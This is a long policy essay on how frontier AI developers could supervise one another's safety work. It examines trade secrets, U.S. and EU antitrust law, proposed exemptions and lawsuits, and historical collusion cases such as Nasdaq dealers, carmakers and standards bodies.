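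A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors don't have it. Training methods and the abilities of an unreleased model clearly qualify, but the fact that a test environment was connected to the internet does not, even if the transcript that revealed it also contains valuable research. An industry body should therefore require developers to separate safety failures from trade secrets and share the failures with every member. Otherwise, a company could keep an embarrassing mistake from its rivals by calling the whole transcript a trade secret.

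### Ways around trade secrets

One option is a secure facility where a rival's engineers would examine files on the developer's own computers, without phones or outside connections. They could take away only a report, which someone would first check for secrets. This would work reasonably well for incident logs and monitoring records but badly for training methods, because an engineer can remember a useful idea without copying any files.

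Developers could instead lend staff to a shared body, as nuclear operators do for INPO's inspections. An engineer on loan would not work on their employer's new models during the loan or for a period afterwards. That period could be fairly short, since developers replace their models often and many secrets would soon lose their value. But an 18-month loan followed by a six-month wait would keep an experienced engineer away from model development for two years, so the employer might send someone it could spare.

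Neutral evaluators avoid most of this difficulty because they have no competing model to improve. For earlier reviews, Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence that it would have been much less likely to give OpenAI. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels. Only the researchers directly involved know that an unreleased model exists or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. Placing six evaluators at each of a dozen developers would take 72 people, far fewer than INPO uses. The harder task would be finding 72 qualified people without close ties to the companies.

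The most promising arrangement would use competitors' skills without giving them the model. Each developer would write tests based on faults it found in its own systems and give them to a neutral evaluator. The evaluator would run the tests on a rival's unreleased model without showing the rival the questions. The rival would get detailed results, while the company that wrote the tests would learn only whether they exposed a serious fault. Because the evaluator would grade the models, companies would be less tempted to trade favors.

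The 2025 joint evaluation suggests that testing a rival's models is practical. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run on another company's models, though it wanted more standard tools. It also had to read many of the answers to discover that its grader was making mistakes. Under the new arrangement, the evaluator would have to do that reading and have enough expert staff to recognize when a rival's test was wrong.

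## Cooperating without breaking antitrust law

When AI developers write common tests, review one another's work or decide together how long to wait before a release, they are competitors making agreements, which American law treats with suspicion. The main statute, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Peer supervision requires agreements between competitors, so anyone designing a scheme needs to know which ones are legally safe and which need permission from Congress.

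### What section 1 prohibits

Section 1 covers only agreements. A developer that decides alone to hold a model back for six months doesn't violate it, even if its rivals then do the same for their own reasons. But an agreement needn't be written down. Courts can infer one when companies behave in a way that would make little sense unless each expected the others to go along.

Since 1911, the Supreme Court has applied the statute only to unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would ban nearly all business contracts. Judges identify unreasonable restraints in two ways. Some agreements are illegal *per se*, or automatically. If competitors fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, a plaintiff only has to prove that they agreed to do so, and their reasons don't matter.

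Judges assess most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, by their overall effect on competition. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The companies can answer that the agreement also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs rarely win these cases, so an agreement is much more likely to survive a lawsuit if judges put it in this category.

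Federal prosecutors can seek prison sentences for automatically illegal agreements, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. Suppose four developers agree to hold back for three months an improvement that would have been worth $2 a month to each of 20 million subscribers. The subscribers would lose $120 million, so the damages would be $360 million. Any one of the four could have to pay the whole amount, because antitrust defendants have no right to make one another contribute.

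Courts usually judge industry standards under the rule of reason. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition if they are based on expert judgment and the procedure keeps members with a stake in the result from biasing it. How courts treat information sharing depends on what companies share and how many of them there are. In 1969 the Court ruled against 18 cardboard box makers, which together supplied about 90 percent of their region, for telling one another their latest prices on request. Frontier AI has fewer sellers. Developers compete on launch dates and new abilities as well as price, so a court could treat information about all three as equally sensitive.

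### Five acts, from safest to riskiest

The table ranks five things that a peer supervision scheme might do, assuming that no statute protects them.

| Act | Likely legal treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a report of a safety flaw | Rule of reason, and probably legal | Including launch dates, prices or customers' plans |
| Agreeing on a common test | Rule of reason, and usually legal | Agreeing not to use a stricter test, or choosing one that newcomers can't afford |
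| Certifying auditors | Rule of reason, with more risk | Fixing audit fees, or agreeing to hire only certified auditors |
| Refusing to deal with a non-member | Possibly illegal automatically | Controlling something the non-member needs to compete |
| Agreeing to delay releases | Probably illegal automatically | Leaving no evidence of a specific danger or an end date |

Reporting a flaw doesn't restrict anyone's conduct, but company lawyers have still been cautious. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified about distillation, in which a company trains a new model on the outputs of another company's model to copy its abilities. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes him as saying that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns,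 they had not discussed how to counter it at all. He also testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

That article argues for new legislation, and its writers' institute helped shape the bill it supports. Companies also have commercial reasons not to help competitors, and citing legal concerns is easier than admitting those reasons. But the complaint is credible, because a researcher who has just found a flaw in a rival's model needs an answer from the legal department that day.

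A common test carries the least antitrust risk if each developer decides for itself what to do with its score. If the developers also agree not to release models that score badly, they have made a conditional agreement to delay, which is riskier. This is a problem for peer supervision, because a test without agreed consequences can't solve the prisoner's dilemma.

Certification can shut out auditors who fail to get it and developers who can't find a certified auditor. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association refused its seal of approval to a gas burner, and the gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The burner's maker alleged that competitors had influenced the tests, and the Supreme Court allowed it to sue. SAFA could reduce this risk by publishing objective criteria, letting rejected auditors appeal and leaving developers free to hire any auditor they like.

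The same case, *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), shows why refusing to deal is riskier than withholding a seal. Under that ruling, boycotts are automatically illegal only in certain cases, typically when the group has market power or controls something its target needs to compete. Several members of the Frontier Model Forum rent cloud computing to smaller developers, and Nvidia, which signed the Joint Commitment, sells them chips. If these companies agreed not to supply a developer that wouldn't join a safety body, they would be withholding something it needs to compete.

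A neutral evaluator reduces the antitrust risk of sharing information but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's contract with METR doesn't limit any competitor. But if METR told each developer when the others planned to launch, and they all slowed down in response, a court could treat METR as the hub of an agreement among the developers. Evaluators therefore need rules about what information they may pass from one company to another.

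### Why safety does not excuse an agreement to delay

The leading case on safety as a defense is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a customer had chosen an engineer, so customers couldn't compare prices. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without considering whether the claim was true. It held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so defendants can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. The Court added that an exception for potentially dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

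The main argument for pacing AI has the same form. Developers say that competition makes them cut corners, so they should agree to compete less. Just Security concludes that coordinated limits on release could count as automatically illegal limits on output, and that public safety arguments fare badly even under the rule of reason. In its example, an executive order asked developers to give the government 30 days' voluntary access before release. If several companies wanted to give more time but feared losing ground, even an agreement between them to do so would carry the same risk.

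The developers would have one respectable counterargument, which is that a minimum testing period lets them offer a product that customers trust. The rule of reason allows arguments that a restriction improves competition. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court refused to condemn limits on dentists' advertising without a fuller inquiry, partly because patients can't easily judge the quality of dental care. Buyers of AI can't easily judge a model's safety either. The argument would work better for a safety seal that developers can decline than for an agreement that nobody will release a model before a set date.

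Delays that each company accepts separately do not raise the same antitrust problem. The government's restrictions of June 2026, for example, required no agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How public supervision earns immunity

Without securities law, much of FINRA's power over brokers would be open to antitrust challenge. In three cases, the Supreme Court has explained when public supervision protects such a body.

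Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange but relied on private telephone lines to firms that did. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to disconnect him and wouldn't tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this would ordinarily be a boycott that is automatically illegal. Congress had told exchanges to regulate their members, but the Court would set antitrust law aside only as far as was necessary to make the securities law work. The SEC had no power to review how the exchange applied its rules to someone like Silver, so no public body was protecting competition. The exchange lost because it had given him no notice or hearing.

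Stronger supervision produced the opposite result in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007). Investors accused leading investment banks of jointly forcing buyers of new shares to pay high commissions or to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Court dismissed the case after considering four things:

- whether the SEC had authority over the conduct
- whether it was using that authority
- whether antitrust suits could produce conflicting requirements
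- whether the conduct was central to the market that securities law regulates

The banks won even though the SEC disapproved of what they were accused of doing, so immunity doesn't depend on the conduct being good. The Court reasoned that an expert regulator should draw the line between permitted cooperation and abuse, because juries across the country would draw it inconsistently. This puts a heavy burden on the regulator, since injured customers lose their own remedy.

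*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned a state agency on which practicing dentists held six of the eight seats. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service that dentists made money from. The Supreme Court denied the board the immunity that states have under antitrust law because nobody independent in the state government had supervised the policy. To qualify, the board needed a supervisor that didn't compete in the market, had the power to veto or change its decisions, and actually reviewed their substance.

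The North Carolina case applies to state bodies, so it would apply if California gave developers power over a licensing commission. A federal SRO would fall under the reasoning in *Silver* and *Credit Suisse* unless Congress wrote an explicit exemption. The four requirements are still a good checklist for either, and an agency that filed an AI body's rules without reading them would not meet them.

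White House encouragement does not count as government supervision. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies propping up gasoline prices were not immune just because officials knew of the plan and tacitly approved it. Companies that signed the Joint Commitment at a White House ceremony would be in much the same position if their regular meetings led to agreements on timing. SAFA, which has no government oversight, would have no immunity either.

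### The request for an exemption

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety discussions between developers "or at least enable" them with a narrow waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The two positions are compatible if Altman was talking about verifying each company's own promises and Amodei was talking about agreeing on the speed of development.

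Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He worried that regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let established companies stop competing with one another. That combination is dangerous, and a supervised SRO would include both regulation and an exemption, which is a reason to give the supervising agency power over entry rules as well as safety rules.

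Other officials were also critical. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects an established company from challengers. The scope of the request is disputed, since Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law.

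Critics of corporate concentration reached a similar view from the left. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, an article from the Open Markets camp, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose structuring safety talks under present conditions until Washington offers better leadership. Their approach fits the law on flaw reports and tests, where developers can already do a good deal, but is less persuasive for a joint delay, because careful procedures don't make a limit on output legal.

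### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Huamani, the complaint alleges that the companies agreed to slow their development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. Most of the alleged coordination was public and took place on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favorably. The complaint also cites the July letter from laboratory staff as an earlier step.

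The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for rules or an exemption. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

The plaintiffs' hardest task is to prove an agreement. A company can praise a competitor's proposal without promising to carry it out, and the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* requires plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible before a case can proceed. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests that he thought the real coordination still lay ahead. The July letter called on governments to act, and antitrust law generally protects people who petition the government, even together. But the plaintiffs can point to the speed of the replies and to Altman's statement that work could begin without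 an exemption. They would benefit much more from evidence that a company had delayed a particular model because it expected its rivals to do the same.

Even a weak case can affect how developers behave. If it survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages about safety and timing, and every meeting of SAFA's working group could provide evidence. Companies' lawyers will probably advise them to meet less or keep fewer records, and fewer records would make later safety investigations harder.

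The suit also raises a problem for public promises that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its conditional promise to match its rivals' safety on its own, but the FTC can challenge an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. A developer that announced it would wait six months if the others did would take a greater risk than one that published the safety standard it meant to follow.

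### What the Banks and Schiff bill would allow

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced an antitrust exemption on July 23, almost two months before the public dispute. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes it as a "narrowly tailored" safe harbor for sharing threat information and coordinating defenses. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) also covers agreements to slow down.

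The bill lists six risks, including theft or distillation of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; substantial help with biological or cyber weapons; loss of human control; and AI that improves itself in a way that makes such harms likely. Companies could exchange information and assistance on these risks. Since assistance includes personnel, they could probably lend engineers to review a rival's safeguards. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI, provided they first described the risk and the restriction to the Justice Department in writing.

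Several conditions limit the protection. A company that is sued has to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its action had another purpose. A company that receives information must have controls to limit other uses of it. These conditions could be hard to meet for a joint delay, which nearly always has some commercial benefit. For example, the company furthest behind gains time to catch up, and a plaintiff would argue that this was the real purpose.

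Besides protecting companies from lawsuits, the exemption could make their agreements enforceable. Courts won't enforce an illegal agreement, so a developer that joins a pact to delay releases can currently break it without owing the others anything. If the pact were legal, developers could write a penalty into it and sue a member that released early. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a large enough penalty would make keeping to the pact the better choice for each developer.

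The sponsors' summary of the bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), says price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization would stay illegal. But the bill's clause ruling these out applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to agreements to delay or limit AI. The exclusive-purpose test would still catch price-fixing disguised as a safety measure, but might miss a sincere boycott, in which members agree to deny computing power to an outsider whose model they consider dangerous.

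The Justice Department would receive notice of a delay but wouldn't have to approve it, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length. The notices would also be secret, so customers might never learn why a model was late. This oversight falls well short of the active supervision that the Supreme Court required of North Carolina.

An earlier version, which Representative Bob Latta offered in June as an amendment to the House defense bill, would have given the government more control (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could have sought an injunction after determining that companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the July bill, if the companies prove good faith and exclusive purpose, the Attorney General can stop them only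 by showing that their action would probably increase the listed risks overall, not by showing that it would seriously harm competition. The July bill also explicitly protects agreements, whereas the June text protected exchanges of information to coordinate strategies. Congress could restore the June safeguards, put a time limit on each delay and have the notices published once security no longer required secrecy.

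Neither version has become law. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* lists the separate Senate bill as pending in the Senate Judiciary Committee; Hawley is a member of that committee. The House version, H.R. 9914, is with the House Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th) Legislative Design*.

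### Comparing the legal routes

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, questioned antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that letting agencies weigh safety against competition might conflict with the *Professional Engineers* decision and would invite other exceptions. The same expert preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. A third wanted direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers had shown their incentives didn't lead to safety.

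A company can seek guidance through a business review letter from the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC. The company describes its plan, and the agency says whether it currently intends to challenge it. Just Security objects that an answer often takes months, but it doesn't have to. In 2020 both agencies committed to answering requests about public health and COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The more serious weakness is that a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or states, so it could not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

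General guidance has the same limitation, and there is now less of it. In late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In 2014 they announced that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity threat information, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed a statutory exemption 20 months later.

That statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, still helps with part of the problem. Developers could use it to share the network addresses of someone trying to steal a model, but probably not to warn each other that a model can help design a pathogen. Roll Call reports that political objections have helped delay a long-term renewal of the law, though a draft AI bill would extend it through fiscal 2035.

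The National Cooperative Research and Production Act may be more useful to SAFA. It requires courts to judge research ventures and standards bodies under the rule of reason, and reduces triple damages to single damages for those that notify the government. The act suits a formal body with written procedures better than researchers who need to talk at short notice. To qualify, a standards body must be open, balance different interests, seek consensus and allow appeals, which may be difficult for one founded by three developers. The act protects only the standards body, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still face triple damages for what they agreed inside it.

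Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, another existing law, comes closer to what Amodei requested. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors to deal with threats to national defense, and it gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. Officials must supervise the meetings, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. The government used this power for medical supplies during the pandemic. The obstacle is political, because an administration that dismisses the companies' request as an attempt to shield themselves from competition is unlikely to sponsor their agreement.

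Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can legally do more safety work together than the dispute suggests. This is right for most of what SAFA plans to do. The table compares the routes, including a supervised SRO of the kind Thomas proposes.

| Route | Best use | Protection from private lawsuits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review letter or advisory opinion | A common test or a certification program | None | Often slow |
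| Cybersecurity law of 2015 | Warnings about theft and hacking | Full, for covered sharing | Omits most AI risks |
| Research and standards law | A formal standards body | Single instead of triple damages | Doesn't protect the body's members |
| Defense Production Act | A government-sponsored agreement | A defense for participants | Needs a willing administration |
| Banks and Schiff bill | Flaw reports and short emergency delays | A defense that companies must prove | Little public control over delays |
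| Supervised SRO | Binding rules, penalties and minimum testing periods | Potentially full, if an agency supervises actively | Needs a new statute |

Developers can share flaw reports and develop tests without waiting for Congress. They could ask now for a review letter on SAFA's certification rules, and would learn something even from a refusal. But a joint delay, such as a rule that every model must spend 60 days in testing, is safest if a public agency approves it, because the agency can check that the period is no longer than the tests require. Congress could also copy a condition from securities law, which forbids FINRA to impose burdens on competition that aren't necessary or appropriate for the law's purposes.

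### European law

An American exemption would not protect developers in the European Union, which applies its own competition law to agreements that affect its market. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint slowdown closely fits that description, and the European Commission has fined carmakers for agreeing to hold back a clean technology. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

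European law allows a broader defense. An agreement can be legal if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Developers could argue that having fewer dangerous models benefits consumers, but they would have to prove it. Standards are easier to defend, because under the Commission's 2023 guidelines they generally raise no concern if anyone can help set them, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and outsiders can use them on fair terms. SAFA's tests could meet these conditions, but SAFA would lose this protection if it made compliance compulsory. A body with binding powers would therefore need separate European legislation or a case for exemption under Article 101.

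## Preventing collusion and the exclusion of rivals

A law that lets developers cooperate on safety also gives them regular opportunities to collude in ways that harm others. They could agree to compete less, which would cost their customers money. They could agree not to make their models safer than the rules require, which would endanger the public. They could also write safety rules that shut out new companies. Stock dealers, carmakers and members of engineering bodies have all been accused of similar conduct, often over meetings that had a legitimate purpose.

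### How Nasdaq dealers avoided competing on price

In the early 1990s, investors on the Nasdaq stock market traded with competing dealers. Each dealer posted a price for buying a stock and a higher price for selling it. The gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price, called the inside spread, was a cost to investors. Most prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so competition could in principle narrow the spread to 12.5 cents.

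*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded stocks. If dealers had used every eighth equally, about half their prices would have ended in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. In 70 of the 100 stocks, including Apple, almost none did. The spread in those stocks was therefore at least 25 cents. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a 12.5-cent spread.

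The pattern alone didn't prove collusion, and *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* argues that the economic characteristics of the stocks explain it. But the government had evidence that the academics lacked, including thousands of hours of taped telephone calls. The SEC found that dealers followed a convention under which a dealer whose own buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart was supposed to change them only in steps of 25 cents. Senior traders taught this to new ones, telephoned people who broke it and sometimes refused to trade with them. An offender might hear, "You're spoiling it for everybody," according to the Justice Department (1996).

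The same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally on Instinet, a private trading system where their prices didn't affect what they charged the public. The stocks were the same, so their characteristics can't easily explain the difference. Yet investigators found no sign that all the dealers had ever met to agree on the convention. One trader testified that it was older than his 35-year career, which would also make it older than Nasdaq.

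Newspapers reported the study on May 26 and 27, 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that virtually all dealers in Apple and Microsoft then began using odd eighths together, and that average spreads in Microsoft, Amgen and Cisco fell by nearly half on May 27. Publicity may not have been the only cause, because an official of the dealers' association had urged dealers at a May 24 meeting to narrow their spreads.

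That association, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), was the SRO that later became part of FINRA, and it also owned the Nasdaq market. Its trading committee discussed the convention in June 1990 and decided that a traders' trade group should deal with it. In 1992 an internal memo recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices from harassment, but the NASD didn't investigate. When the study appeared, the NASD issued denials and commissioned research to discredit the findings.

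In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which had already given outsiders a majority on its board and moved regulation into a separate subsidiary. The NASD also agreed to have legally trained officers preside over disciplinary hearings and to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. In a separate settlement, 24 dealers agreed to record a sample of their traders' calls and to let Justice Department officials arrive unannounced to listen.

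AI developers could develop a similar convention without signing anything. Executives might come to regard a six-month gap between major models as responsible behavior, and call anyone who planned to release sooner. *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) argues that technology executives are too competitive to form a cartel and that Mark Zuckerberg wants no part of one. Rivalry alone didn't protect Nasdaq's investors, even though the average stock had 11 dealers. But those dealers depended on trading with one another, so a dealer suffered when others refused to trade with it. Most AI developers depend less on their rivals, except those that rent computing power from one. A single large holdout could also make a joint slowdown too expensive for the rest.

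The Instinet example also suggests a way to test a developer's reasons for delaying a model's public release. If the developer cites safety but sells the model privately to buyers who face no extra vetting or safeguards, safety probably isn't the reason.

### How carmakers held back cleaner engines

In 1955 American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging one another. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association, alleging that this cooperation was part of a conspiracy to delay the controls. According to the complaint, the companies had agreed that none would install a device before the others.

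California's experience made the allegation plausible. State law required exhaust controls once officials had approved at least two devices, and the carmakers said they couldn't be ready before their 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices made by other companies. The carmakers then said they could fit their own controls to 1966 models. The carmakers settled the federal case later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the conspiracy had existed.

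A company that installs a safeguard early shows regulators that the safeguard works, and they may then require it of every company. One carmaker might still have profited from being first, perhaps by attracting customers who cared about smog, so the others had a reason to want it to promise to wait.

The European Commission found a clearer case of collusion in 2021. Engineers from BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue removes more nitrogen oxides but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured one another that none would clean its exhaust much better than the law required, although the technology would have allowed it.

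The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first decision against a cartel that only restricted technical development and did not fix prices or divide up markets. The same engineers could cooperate legally on one part of the system and collude on another, since the Commission had no objection to some of the companies' other joint work, such as standardizing the opening through which drivers refill the tank.

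A rule that requires AI developers to test for 30 days could turn into an understanding that none of them will test for longer, because a developer that did would find more faults and give legislators a reason to lengthen the minimum for everyone. An AI law should therefore define every common standard as a minimum and prohibit any agreement not to exceed it.

Outsiders could look for such an agreement by comparing how long each developer tests its models. If every test lasts exactly 30 days, that would be a reason to ask questions but not proof, because each company may have decided separately to do the minimum the law requires. Messages in which one developer complains about another's longer tests would be much stronger evidence.

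### How standards bodies shut out competing products

*Allied Tube* (1988) was a dispute over a safety rule for the pipes that protect electrical wiring in buildings. Most of these pipes were steel. A private body, the National Fire Protection Association, wrote the main American electrical code, which many states and cities adopted as law. A manufacturer of plastic pipe proposed that the code allow its product too, and the association's expert panels agreed. The proposal then needed a majority at the association's 1980 annual meeting.

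The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied Tube's recruits included employees from divisions that sold no electrical products, and a sales director's wife. Organizers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

The steel companies' argument that plastic pipe might give off toxic fumes in a fire had a scientific basis. But they won by packing the meeting, without persuading the experts. A jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled, and the Supreme Court upheld the steel company's liability.

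Excluding a rival took much less organization in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). Hydrolevel made a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low, and in 1971 it won an important customer from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the engineering society's subcommittee on heating boilers. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped prepare a letter asking whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the society's safety code.

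The society passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply suggesting that such a device was unsafe. The society sent the reply on its letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. Hydrolevel had gone out of business by the time the Supreme Court ruled on the case. The Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though they were acting to benefit a competitor.

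The NASD excluded companies when they applied to join. Most members of its New York committee worked for dealers, who disliked an automatic system for small orders. Starting in 1993, the committee encouraged close scrutiny of applicants that seemed likely to use the system heavily. Some applicants faced long delays and restrictions that the NASD's own rules didn't authorize.

Established developers in an AI standards body could exclude a newcomer by outvoting it. A committee could also interpret a test so that the newcomer's model fails, or the body could delay the newcomer's application. We worry most about unfair interpretation, as in Hydrolevel, because officials would often have to decide whether an unfamiliar safeguard satisfied a rule written for a different kind of model.

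### What compliance costs a newcomer

A rule can also exclude companies if compliance costs every developer the same amount, for example $50 million a year, regardless of size.

| Developer's annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.1 percent |
| $2 billion | 2.5 percent |
| $100 million | 50 percent |

The largest developer might even favor the rule for commercial reasons. If a newcomer would have taken 1 percent of its revenue, keeping the newcomer out preserves $500 million in sales, ten times the cost of compliance. The developer's employees may sincerely believe in the rule without noticing how much it benefits their employer.

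Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so compliance would add little to the barrier to entry. For a company that spends $2 billion on training, compliance costs of $50 million would add 2.5 percent. Comparing those costs with revenue can exaggerate the burden, since a developer with sales of $100 million may have raised billions from investors. Thomas also expects the supervising agency to catch unfair rules, and he would let potential entrants and their investors object during public comment.

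This answer is good for a company that follows today's leaders by spending as much as they do, but weaker for one that gets close to the frontier cheaply, perhaps by improving an open model. If that company spends $50 million on development, compliance doubles its costs. The answer also doesn't cover exclusion by interpretation, since McDonnell & Miller excluded Hydrolevel with one letter and didn't need to raise its costs.

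Congress could adjust the duties to a developer's size. A small company's model could be just as dangerous as a large one's, so waiving some of its tests would be the simplest option but a risky one. A better arrangement would require the same tests of any model with the same dangerous abilities and have larger members pay for small developers' tests. If four developers with revenue of $50 billion each shared a newcomer's entire $50 million bill, each would pay $12.5 million, or 0.025 percent of its revenue. Paperwork, such as annual governance reports, could still vary with size without weakening the tests.

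### The complaints from Cohere and open-model developers

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, responded to Amodei's pacing essay the next day. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them and deciding how fast the technology progresses, an arrangement Gomez calls "a cartel by any other name".

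Gomez compares it with the credit rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC recognized three agencies for use in its financial rules without publishing criteria that others could meet. He points out that 25 years later there were still only three, and that they went on to give top ratings to risky mortgage securities. The SEC had recognized several others in the meantime, but mergers reduced the number again. The comparison is still a useful warning for SAFA, which plans to certify auditors. If SAFA doesn't publish its criteria, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it rejected an auditor for incompetence or because it wanted to keep that auditor out.

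Cohere has a commercial interest in this dispute because it sells AI to businesses and competes with the companies it criticizes, but its complaint about who writes the rules doesn't depend on its motives. A few days after the essay, The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reported Gomez's view that a small group of Silicon Valley companies shouldn't be left in charge of safety.

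*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA will become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers will have little say in its standards. SAFA's first round of assessments is expected to leave out Meta and many open-model developers. If their models become capable enough, SAFA's standards could apply to them later, and they would then have to follow rules written by their competitors.

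Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among 77 signatories of a July letter supporting open models, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley’s defence of open AI models* (Hemmadi, 2026). BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* describes Anthropic as the main exception, although Amodei agreed that open models strengthen competition. But signing a letter does little to commit a company when a committee later decides what a particular test requires.

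Some rules could exclude open models even if compliance were cheap. A developer can't filter every user's questions or withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. A rule that required filtering or withdrawal would resemble an electrical code that allowed only steel pipe. A fairer rule would limit how much help a model can give someone making a pathogen, including after that person has tried to remove its safeguards. Some open models might still fail, but they would fail because of a danger that an independent tester could demonstrate.

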